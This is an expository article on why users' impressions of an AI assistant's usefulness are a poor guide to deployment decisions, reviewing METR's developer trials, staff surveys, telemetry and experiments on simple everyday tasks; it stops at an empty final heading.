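# Why felt usefulness of AI assistants is an unreliable signal for deployment decisions

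## What felt usefulness is and how it is compared with measured benefit

Felt usefulness, or perceived benefit, is a user's own judgment of how much an AI assistant helps. An AI assistant is a program that drafts text, answers questions or writes code on request. When a manager decides whether to renew the company's subscription to one, the only evidence may be that most of the staff say it saves them time. Measured benefit is the difference the assistant makes to an outcome that does not depend on the user's opinion, such as time, errors, test scores or pay. The two can differ by a lot. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found in early 2025 that programmers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Deployment decisions include releasing, buying, renewing, expanding, restricting or withdrawing an AI system. Companies face these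 decisions, and regulators face some of them too.

A manager should first check whether staff are reporting satisfaction or time saved. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a study of 2,898 engineers at one company, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but around 60% reported that it saved them less than an hour. People can like a tool for many reasons, so a satisfaction score is not an estimate of time saved.

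When the impression forms also matters. Staff forecast how useful the assistant will be before they use it, feel that they are going quickly or slowly while they use it, and estimate afterwards what it saved. Each of these judgments can be wrong independently of the others. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) told 28 students that an ordinary mouse had AI support in two of three rounds of a clicking task. The students expected to do better in those rounds, but their speed, their accuracy and the ratings of workload and usability they gave afterwards did not differ between rounds.

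An older experiment in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) had a different result. Participants solved 40 word puzzles with a supposed AI that watched them through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty, and 40 without it, though no AI was present in either case. They expected to solve about 24 with the AI and 21 without. Afterward they still rated their performance higher with it, although they solved about 61% either way. In a companion experiment with separate groups, the webcam story had no significant effect on ratings, but a simpler story about an AI that responded to errors did. The mouse study was too small to detect a slight effect. Mentioning AI therefore seems to raise forecasts fairly readily, but it only sometimes raises later ratings.

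Memory also distorts felt usefulness. People tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end, and to neglect how long it lasted. If that holds for office work, an employee whose manager asks how long a task took may remember the moment a full draft appeared and forget the twenty minutes spent correcting it.

### What the manager wants to infer

Even if the staff are right about the time saved, the manager may infer more from their praise than it supports. Capability is what the assistant can do when things go well. Reliability is how consistently it does so across ordinary work, including awkward cases. Safety concerns harm to the user, to customers or to people who never use the tool.

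An employee who watches an assistant produce a usable summary of a contract learns something about its capability. She learns less about its reliability, because she would have to notice the wrong summaries, and a fluent wrong summary looks much like a right one. If any harm it causes is rare or falls on someone else, she may learn almost nothing about its safety.

Users themselves distinguish, to some extent, between how good a tool is and how much it helps them. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviews 45 papers on AI coding assistants. Most results on productivity were positive, but five of the eight results on how developers judged the tool itself were negative, mainly because of inaccurate output such as invented or incorrect code. Eight results are limited evidence, but the pattern is plausible because a tool can often be wrong and still help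 overall.

Capability tests do not answer the manager's question either, because an assistant can score well on a benchmark and still save this office very little. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* distinguishes testing AI systems against technical benchmarks from impact evaluation, which assesses what changed because people used the system.

### The counterfactual and how to estimate it

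A worker who says an assistant saved an hour is comparing the afternoon that happened with a counterfactual one, in which the same worker did the same work without the assistant. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so the worker has to imagine it. The word-puzzle experiments give some idea of why this is hard. In the version with separate groups, Kosch and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own performance correlated moderately with their real scores (0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match), and roughly equally in every group. Participants therefore had some sense of how they had done, but they couldn't see how they would have done under a different description.

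A randomized trial can estimate the assistant's effect on a group, though not on any one person. Researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get the assistant. The two groups are then alike on average, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the assistant caused the difference. The manager could run such a trial by giving a random part of the staff access first and the rest later, which is one of the options in the UK government guidance. If everyone already has access, the manager can randomly choose who receives training and encouragement to use the assistant.

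A trial still covers only the people who join and the tasks they bring. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing share of programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour, and that 30% to 50% of those it surveyed were holding back some tasks for the same reason. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by systematic differences between the people or tasks in a study and those left out. The study loses the people who expect the most from AI and the tasks they expect it to help with most. If those expectations have any basis, the trial will understate the benefit.

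Telemetry, the automatic record of activity in software, can run for months without recruiting volunteers for each task, but the activity it records may not be useful work. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared a survey of programmers with logs from their code editors. In the survey, 82.3% reported higher productivity. In the logs, the amount that AI users typed grew by 587 characters a month, against 75 for non-users. These results are consistent, but they don't establish that AI made the programmers more productive, because a good programmer may spend a day deleting code, and users may have differed from non-users in ways unrelated to the tool.

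Finished work is a better measure than keystrokes. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, cites earlier research that used subscription data or telemetry to count merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a team has accepted). The reported increases range from a few percent to over 60%, so a manager can't assume that someone else's figure will apply to their own team.

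Administrative records, such as payroll and tax data, are even further removed from the individual task. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official monthly records of earnings and hours. They compared changes in pay and hours after chatbots arrived between users and similar non-users. They found no effect on either and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result held even among workers who reported substantial productivity gains.

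The gains those workers reported may have been real even though the records don't show them. Among the chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which leaves their hours unchanged. Their pay rises only if their employer passes on some of the gain. The company accounts available to Humlum and Vestergaard ended in 2022, too early to show any extra output. The study does establish that two years of chatbot use had not raised average pay.

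Surveys are cheap and can cover things that logs do not record, such as whether work has become more tiring, but their results depend heavily on the wording and on who replies. Wittig and colleagues give the example of "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone who disagrees may mean that nothing changed or that the tool made things worse, so the item cannot measure harm. In their review, 71% of the productivity results based on perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. This is a loose comparison, because the two sets of results often concern different outcomes in different studies. When METR surveyed technical workers in early 2026, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

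### The perception gap, and speed against value

The perception gap is perceived benefit minus measured benefit, for the same outcome and in the same unit. It is positive when people overestimate the benefit and negative when they underestimate it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5, a gap of about 48 seconds. The gap can't be calculated for the Danish study because the minutes workers say they save and the kroner they earn are different outcomes.

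Time may also be the wrong outcome to ask about. Speed gain is how much faster a person does a given set of tasks, while value gain is how much more useful their total work becomes. The two differ because people change which tasks they do when some start to take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. An assistant halves the time for each pull request but doesn't speed up the documents.

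With AI, the engineer could do her old day's work in six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. (Uplift is the factor or percentage by which AI raises speed or output.) But she still works eight hours, half on each activity, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the uplift measured on the new workload is 50%. The value gain lies between the two figures, because the four additional pull requests were not worth the time they would have taken without AI. If value equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, the formula METR uses for illustration, the gain is 41%.

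Task substitution means moving to tasks that AI speeds up, including some that would not otherwise have been worth doing. As AI saves more time, the gaps widen between the uplift on old tasks, the uplift on new tasks and the gain in value. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, and the value gain is 124%. METR calls projects that people take on only because AI has reduced the time they take "Cadillac tasks". The value gain falls between the two uplifts only if the engineer knows how much AI speeds up each task. People allocate their time by the uplift they perceive, and if they misjudge it, the ordering can reverse.

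Self-reports show a similar split. In the METR survey, 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 3 times in speed, but median gains of 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on how the question was worded. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the correlation between the time workers said they saved and the change they reported in their output was 0.008, practically zero. So even if an employee reports her speed gain accurately, her manager could still pay too much for the assistant.

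### Bias and lack of information

Suppose a trial in one department finds that staff overstate their time savings by 20 minutes a day, whichever tool they use. The manager can correct for this constant bias by subtracting 20 minutes from each reported daily saving, and she can still use the reports to compare products.

Reports can also be uninformative, and subtracting the average error does not fix that. Suppose staff report that every tool saves 30 minutes, when half the tools save an hour and the other half save nothing. Their average error is zero, but their reports are useless for choosing between tools because they are the same for every tool.

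Real impressions probably fall between these cases. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six language models for three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to a recruiter and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, a web page described the model accurately, or as stronger or weaker than it was. Participants produced better work with stronger models, but the description had no significant effect on quality. Their opinions of the model shifted over the session, but the quality of their work did not predict the shift (standardized coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on two rating scales). The shift was predicted by whether the model had met their expectations and by how much their confidence in working with it had grown (coefficients from 0.36 to 0.50).

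This finding has limits. An AI judge scored the work and agreed only modestly with human raters, who agreed no better with one another. Noisy scores can hide a real relationship, although these were good enough to tell strong models from weak ones. Everyone in the experiment worked with a model, so it concerns the quality of the output and not the benefit over working alone. People who had read an inflated description of the model lowered their opinion of it after using it, and people who had read a modest one raised theirs, so use moved opinions part of the way towards the truth. This suggests that the impressions carried some information, but apparently not much.

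Suppose a manager thinks an AI assistant is as likely to help as not, and that staff praise 80% of tools that help and 70% of tools that don't. Out of 200 tools, half of which help, staff would praise 80 that help and 70 that don't. Since 80 of the 150 praised tools help, praise from staff should raise the manager's estimate only from 50% to about 53%. If staff instead praised 80% of tools that help and 20% of tools that don't, praise should raise her estimate to 80%.

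The strength of praise as evidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which staff praise tools that help and tools that don't. If those rates are 80% and 70%, praise barely shifts even odds, however enthusiastic the comments are. A lukewarm response would be more informative. Among 100 tools that help and 100 that don't, 50 would go without praise, and only 20 of those, or 40%, would help. Polling more people improves the evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent, and staff who sat through the same launch presentation probably share an expectation. A staff survey also doesn't supply the two rates, because learning how often people praise tools that don't help requires measuring the help as well.

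## Experienced programmers in the METR trials of 2025 and 2026

When METR published its 2026 survey, its own trial from the first half of 2025 was the only study of AI and productivity it knew of that had combined self-reports with a field experiment on the same people. The trial is weak evidence of how fast programmers work with today's models, but it is still the most direct measurement of how badly they can misjudge a tool's effect on their speed.

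### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal probability, to allow or forbid generative AI. It was allowed on 136 tasks and forbidden on 110. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported how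 long each task took, including any changes that reviewers requested. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers had to define their tasks before random assignment because AI can inflate other measures of output, such as lines of code or the number of pull requests. Someone with an AI tool may write longer code or split one change into three without getting more work done.

The researchers calculated the effect as the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without AI, minus one, so a negative number means AI saved time. The developers forecast an effect of −24%, and after the study they estimated it had been −20%. The measured effect was +19%, so tasks took longer when developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, of +2% to +39%.

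Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI. On average, the developers expected it to take 76 minutes with AI, and afterwards they believed it had taken 80. It actually took 119, with an uncertainty range of 102 to 139. The perception gap was therefore 39 minutes (METR rounds this to 40 percentage points). Their forecasts had been off by 43 minutes, so using the tools throughout the study reduced their error by only four minutes.

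The overestimate is better established than the slowdown. If the true figure were 102 minutes, AI would have made almost no difference to speed, but the developers would still have overestimated its benefit by 22 minutes. The size of the slowdown also depends on a statistical adjustment. An unadjusted comparison of average times gives a 34% increase with AI. But the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, so METR corrected for this.

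The developers who made the mistaken estimate also reported their own working times, with the screen recordings as a check. They misjudged how working with AI compared with working without it, but they were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without.

Outside experts made even less accurate predictions than the developers. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists predicted that AI would cut working time by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%. These experts weren't doing the tasks, so the pleasant feel of using an assistant can't explain their error. The developers probably started with a similar expectation and learned too little from the work to abandon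 it.

### Why the work took longer

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity, at intervals of about ten seconds, and analyzed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

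Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and they lost more time on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex. Much of the knowledge the work required was unwritten, so the AI tools lacked it. The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

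The fifth explanation is over-optimism. Developers could ignore AI on any task, so if they had known when it helped, they would have used it only then and lost little time beyond some experimenting. The 19% slowdown suggests that they kept choosing AI on tasks where it slowed them down. Alternatively, they may have knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said that AI took less effort, although Becker and colleagues rated the evidence for this explanation as unclear. They also warned that the whole analysis of causes is speculative, because the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

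One participant, who maintains jsdom, a program of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser, completed 19 tasks over a month of weekends, nine of them with AI allowed. One of those nine, a batch of tests that should have taken an hour, took 4 hours and 20 minutes, partly because the agent kept ignoring conventions visible in neighboring files. On another, a model kept adding a constant that did not exist in the web standard it was supposed to follow. Looking back through notes on each task, the maintainer found a lot of wasted time and was not surprised that AI had slowed the work down while making it feel faster. Getting the agent to produce repetitive tests had been a kind of game, and more fun than typing them out.

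The overruns in this account prove little, because the maintainer also overestimated some tasks and underestimated others when working without AI. The account is more useful for explaining the perception gap. If steering an agent is more engaging than typing, people may mistake less effort or boredom for less time.

### Objections to the first trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample. Every developer worked both with and without AI, which removes much of the noise from differences between people, but the confidence interval still only just excludes zero. The trial's implications for other programmers are even less certain. A Bayesian reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, treats the trial as one of many that researchers could have run with other people, projects and tools. One trial can't show how much the results of such trials would vary, so the reanalysis uses estimates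 of that variation from collections of medical and economic trials.

If programming trials vary about as much as medical and economic ones, the probability that AI tools of the time slowed developers down on average was between 66% and 79%. A repeat of the trial in a different setting could plausibly have found that developers took anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. The estimate for METR's own 16 developers hardly changed. These ranges suggest that a manager elsewhere could not have inferred much about her own team from the trial. Becker and colleagues similarly note that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also cite earlier trials in which AI made developers 21% and 56% faster on artificial tasks, one of which was to write a very basic web server.

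The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected that AI tools have a steep learning curve and that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. Becker and colleagues had looked for such an effect and found that developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others, with no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This only partly answers the objection, because only about seven of the 16 developers had used Cursor before and some skills take longer than 50 hours to learn. The jsdom maintainer, who had little experience with AI agents, doubted that inexperience was a major cause of the slowdown.

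Developers may also have been slower with AI because they did more work. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they had AI, and some of the extra code may have been useful. But the finished changes looked similar in quality, and reviewers' requests took about as long to address. Developers who said their tasks had grown in scope were also slowed down less than the others, when they should have been slowed down more if extra work were the cause.

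All these objections concern the slowdown and don't explain why the developers thought they had been faster. If the participants were unskilled with Cursor, then unskilled users overestimated how much it helped them, and most of a company's staff are unskilled when it adopts a new tool. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites studies with a similar pattern, in which early code-completion tools had modest or no measurable effects although developers viewed them positively.

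Becker and colleagues expected more reliable or faster AI to speed up developers like these, so the objection that the tools are old doesn't contradict them. METR soon tried to check that expectation.

### The follow-up begun in August 2025

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial with newer tools and more developers. Ten of the original developers returned, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. As before, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

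| Estimate | Effect on time | A 100-minute task takes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | 76 minutes | |
| Developers' later estimate, early 2025 | −20% | 80 minutes | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | 119 minutes | 102 to 139 minutes |
| Measured, follow-up, returning developers | −18% | 82 minutes | 62 to 109 minutes |
| Measured, follow-up, new developers | −4% | 96 minutes | 85 to 109 minutes |

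The estimate for the original developers moved from 19% more time with AI to 18% less, a difference of 37 minutes on a 100-minute task. The signs are easy to misread, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the estimate as "essentially unchanged".

Both of the new intervals include 100 minutes, so neither group's result rules out that AI had no effect. The intervals for the original developers in the two trials also overlap slightly, between 102 and 109 minutes. METR worried more that the people and tasks in the trial no longer represented ordinary work. It called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much AI's effect had grown.

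The main reason was a selection effect from developers who refused to work without AI or withheld tasks. One original participant wanted to help METR update its findings but felt torn because they liked using AI so much. A new recruit avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without, for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without it.

In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 10 minutes on six of them and 60 minutes on the other four, so the average saving is 30 minutes. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that gain most from the trial, the average saving on the remaining seven is about 17 minutes. Even if those seven tasks are properly randomized, the trial would underestimate the average saving across all ten by almost half.

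Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest without AI, the completed tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

METR had meanwhile cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks developers were reluctant mainly because they expected more of AI, but accepts that the lower pay contributed. Because the pay and the tools changed together, nobody can say exactly how much of the reluctance each caused.

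Working time had also become harder to record. By late 2025 many developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work unsupervised for some time. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something unrelated during the 40 minutes in between. The recorded time could reasonably be 20 minutes or 60. METR considers the recorded times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. The quality of the finished work sometimes differed too, for example in how many tests a developer chose to write.

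### Why METR thinks the estimate is too low

Errors in recorded time could bias the estimate in either direction, but the missing developers and tasks were mostly those for which expectations of AI were high. METR therefore considers its figures a likely lower bound on the benefit. Only a minority of developers and tasks seems to be affected, which limits the bias, but the heaviest users of AI are probably missing. From this and what participants reported, METR concluded that AI probably did speed up open-source developers by the end of 2025.

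The conversations with participants are weak support for that conclusion, given how wrong participants had been earlier in the year. Turning down paid work is more persuasive than an enthusiastic answer because it means giving up money, but it shows only that developers prefer to work with AI. One developer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which could refer to time, effort, or both.

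The argument for a lower bound requires that AI speeds up tasks more when developers expect larger savings. Developers could rank their tasks correctly even if they were far too optimistic on average, as they were in early 2025. The blogger TFD (2026) tested this on METR's released data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI reduced working time by an estimated 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

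METR's argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence is thin. TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, leaned towards one that produced a large difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty. Saving an hour is also possible only on tasks that would take more than an hour, so the comparison may partly reflect the length of the tasks. Even if the 12% is right, the developers were much too optimistic. On a task that would take two hours without AI, they expected to save at least an hour, but a 12% reduction saves about 14 minutes.

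TFD also made a rough correction for the missing data. It assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains resembled the largest in the sample, which gave an overall time reduction of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to lean high, but they could still be too low, because a task that takes two hours instead of 20 has a far larger reduction than they allow for. Reanalysis cannot settle this, because there are no results for tasks that developers never submitted.

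### What technical workers reported in 2026

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They reported a median speedup of 3 times, which would cut a 100-minute task to about 33 minutes. The difference between this figure and the follow-up's 82 or 96 minutes doesn't measure a perception gap, because the people, the tasks and in many cases the tools were different.

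On one of the questions about value, respondents' median answer rose from 1.3 times for March 2025 to 2 times for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. March 2025 falls within the period of the first trial, when developers took longer with AI but believed it was saving them time, so a remembered gain from that month is weak evidence of an actual gain.

METR checked the answers for consistency. Different measures of value correlated moderately, and METR excluded only 10 of 359 respondents for implausible patterns of answers. This suggests that most people answered with some care, but their answers could still be wrong. The developers in the first trial were also consistent, forecasting 24% and later estimating 20%.

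METR looked into the most extreme answers, which came from seven people who had claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more measures of value, and doubted most of them. It could inspect public work by two of these people and was confident both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others, whose descriptions of what AI agents could do did not match its own experience. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

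The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence. Nobody had to pay, some respondents named sums larger than their estimated salary, and the employer gets much of the benefit of an employee's extra output.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suggests that its staff, knowing about the first trial, may have adjusted their estimates towards the truth, or may have adjusted them too far. They may also do different kinds of work, or have fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Choosing between these explanations would require an independent measure of how much AI helps METR's staff.

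### Estimating time savings from transcripts

A study by METR's Amy Deng, published in February 2026, estimated how much time Claude Code saved seven of METR's technical staff. It used 5,305 transcripts of their work from January. A language model estimated from a condensed version of each transcript how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. Deng divided this by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The resulting ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

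Deng regards these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out the rest of the job. If someone spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings, their overall speedup for the day is 2.5 times. People also use Claude Code for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member reviewed eight of their own contributions and judged that the equivalent of three and a half, making up about 47% of the estimated time, would not have happened without AI.

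The estimates of time without AI are also rough. Deng compared the model's estimates with 34 made by staff and found that the model's were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high. The staff were also guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. The method for counting time spent with AI is rough too, because it counts a single short message as ten minutes and half an hour of reading generated code without typing as nothing.

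For a few days, several staff members also estimated how much faster Claude Code had made them. All their estimates were lower than the figure from the transcripts, which reverses the pattern of the first trial. People's impressions of a tool's benefit therefore don't always exceed other estimates of it. But the transcript figures were probably too high, so the staff may not have underestimated the benefit. It also remains unclear why METR's staff gave low answers in the survey.

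The person with the largest savings usually ran more than two agents at once, while the others mostly ran one. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may have missed much of what developers gain by running agents in parallel. But the extra tasks agents complete this way may be worth less than the main one.

### Trials and field data from later in 2026

By November 2026 METR had tried a design that did not require anyone to work without AI. In the pilot behind *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

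This design avoids much of what made the follow-up unreliable. Participants can't withhold tasks when there is only one, and people who refuse to give up AI can still join. But it measures the advantage of one model over another, not how either compares with no AI. That may be the right comparison for a manager deciding whether to pay for a newer model. Participants could also measure their results at every step, which many programming tasks don't allow, so the 1.8 figure may not apply to the rest of a team's work.

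Trials of single tasks also don't measure what happens to the code afterwards. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms introduced coding agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished work items did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Firms did not adopt the tools at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a trial. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, some randomized field experiments found more merged pull requests among developers with AI, while others found no significant change.

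Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A developer who drafts a change in half the time may be right about her own speed but know little about the extra hour a colleague spends checking it.

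## Predicted and actual time saved on simple everyday tasks

METR's programmers were judging tasks with many interruptions and detours, so they could easily lose track of what AI had contributed. Losing track should be harder on a task that takes a minute or two. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports three studies, with 2,691 participants in total, of tasks that most people can do without help. The researchers preregistered all three studies, recording their plans in advance.

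The study recruited US adults online and used 12 kinds of task, each with an easy and a harder version. Participants might have to add two numbers or seven, name one Olympic medalist or five, find a spelling mistake, or write a thank-you message. The AI assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

### How often people chose AI

In one study, 498 people each did four tasks with an AI chat window below the answer box. They used it on 47% of the tasks. People in a separate sample, who only read the tasks, said they would prefer AI's help on 33%. The gap was larger on the easy versions, where people used AI on 38% of tasks and the separate sample said they would prefer its help on 20%. Almost nobody said they would want AI to work out which day comes two days after Monday, but more than 21% of the people given that question used it.

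The researchers conclude that people don't realize how much they use AI. The evidence is indirect, because the 33% comes from a question about preference, not a forecast, and the people who answered it had no chat window in front of them. The study also counted a single prompt as use, even if the person only wanted to check an answer they already knew. One participant in a later study said they used AI "because it was there."

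Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 people which kinds of help with personal questions they most often sought from AI, then compared their answers with their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind, and people tended to underreport asking AI to judge or decide something for them. This suggests that people remember their own AI use poorly, though it doesn't show that they underestimate their total use, and the two papers share some authors.

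Quick questions may be especially easy to overlook. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), 87% of 53 respondents had used AI to look up specific information in the past 30 days. But when they chose tasks to reflect on, they often picked writing and technical work, and only a handful of the 107 tasks involved looking something up or learning about a topic. The study was about how much people felt the results were their own, which favors tasks with a finished product. Still, if employees answer a staff survey the same way, they will rate the assistant on the report it helped them write and leave out dozens of small questions.

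### Predicted and actual savings

To compare expected with actual savings, the researchers asked 600 people to predict how much time and effort tasks would take. They randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks with or without AI, and a hidden timer recorded how long they took.

| | Predicted time | Actual time | Predicted effort (1 to 7) | Actual effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
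| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 0.90 | 0.62 |

On average, people predicted their unaided time to within about five seconds, but they expected tasks to take half as long with AI as they actually did. Misjudging the time with AI therefore accounts for about 43 seconds of the 48-second gap between predicted and actual time saved. This optimism was largely specific to AI. When offered help from another, highly intelligent participant instead, people expected to save only about 11 seconds.

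The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. On the easy versions, AI raised the average time from 60 to 70 seconds. The overall saving implies that AI saved somewhat more than 20 seconds on the harder versions.

The time saved varied much more between individual tasks. AI saved 89 seconds on writing a five-sentence product review and 31 seconds on adding seven numbers. It added 35 seconds to naming the color that white and black make, and 31 seconds to naming one Olympic medalist. It clearly sped up six of the 24 tasks and slowed down five. The average saving therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose, and an office that does more of the tasks AI sped up would save more time.

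These times also leave out the benefit of fewer bad answers with AI. Before comparing the times, the researchers removed wrong and low-quality answers, which made up 4.7% of the answers without AI and 2.3% of those with it.

### Where the time went

The researchers divided the time with AI into writing the prompt, waiting for the reply, and reading and using it. Prompting took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than the 43 seconds people had predicted for the whole task. Reading and using the reply took another 37.6 seconds. Together these account for the full 86 seconds, so waiting must have taken very little time. GPT-4o took 2.89 seconds to reply in a companion experiment by the same team, described in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

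Someone who adds 27 and 56 in their head can type 83 straight away. With a chatbot, they have to enter the sum, read the reply and put the number in the answer box. Prompting time presumably includes reading the task, which people working alone also had to do, so not all of it is extra. Participants copied 41% of their prompts directly from the instructions. Tasks took 66 seconds when they did this and 102 seconds when they didn't, although some of that difference may come from differences in the people and tasks.

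The experiment probably overestimates how much AI slows people down on easy tasks, because everyone in the AI group had to send at least one prompt. An employee who already knows the answer can ignore the chatbot. But when participants in the other studies could choose, many still used it on easy tasks.

A faster model would have saved these participants at most about three more seconds. But if each reply had taken 20 seconds, as it can with models that reason at length before answering, the average saving of 7.5 seconds would have become a loss of about 10. People may not use an assistant less when it is this slow. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants sent prompts and copied replies at similar rates whether they had to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds, even though 82% noticed the longest delay.

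Much of the lost time came from the chat window, so an assistant built into the document might do better. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), AI suggestions appeared in the text whenever a writer paused, without a prompt. The median writer finished a short essay in 213 seconds with suggestions and 237 without, a saving of about 10%. But writers still had to decide whether the AI's text was any good, and they spent around 110 seconds not writing while suggestions were on the screen. Another experiment with AI suggestions, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), found no reliable difference in completion time on either of its two tasks.

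### Effort

People also expected AI to save more effort than it did, though it did save some. On a standard questionnaire covering mental demand, hurry, success, hard work and stress, participants with AI rated their effort 0.62 points lower on a seven-point scale, compared with a predicted 0.90. People had misjudged how long the work would take with AI, but they predicted the effort of working with AI accurately and overestimated the effort of working without it.

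A hidden timer can't measure effort, so this comparison is between the effort people expected and the effort they reported. Random assignment still makes it fairly good evidence that AI made the tasks feel easier. When people could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99). This could be a selection effect, because people were more likely to use AI on tasks they found difficult.

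The paper calls much of this AI use inefficient because it didn't meaningfully save time or effort. That is too harsh, given the paper's own results from random assignment. Someone who uses AI to do a task in the same time but with less strain may be making a sensible choice, even if they misjudge how long it takes. The reduced strain may be part of why they misjudge it.

### Does experience correct the error?

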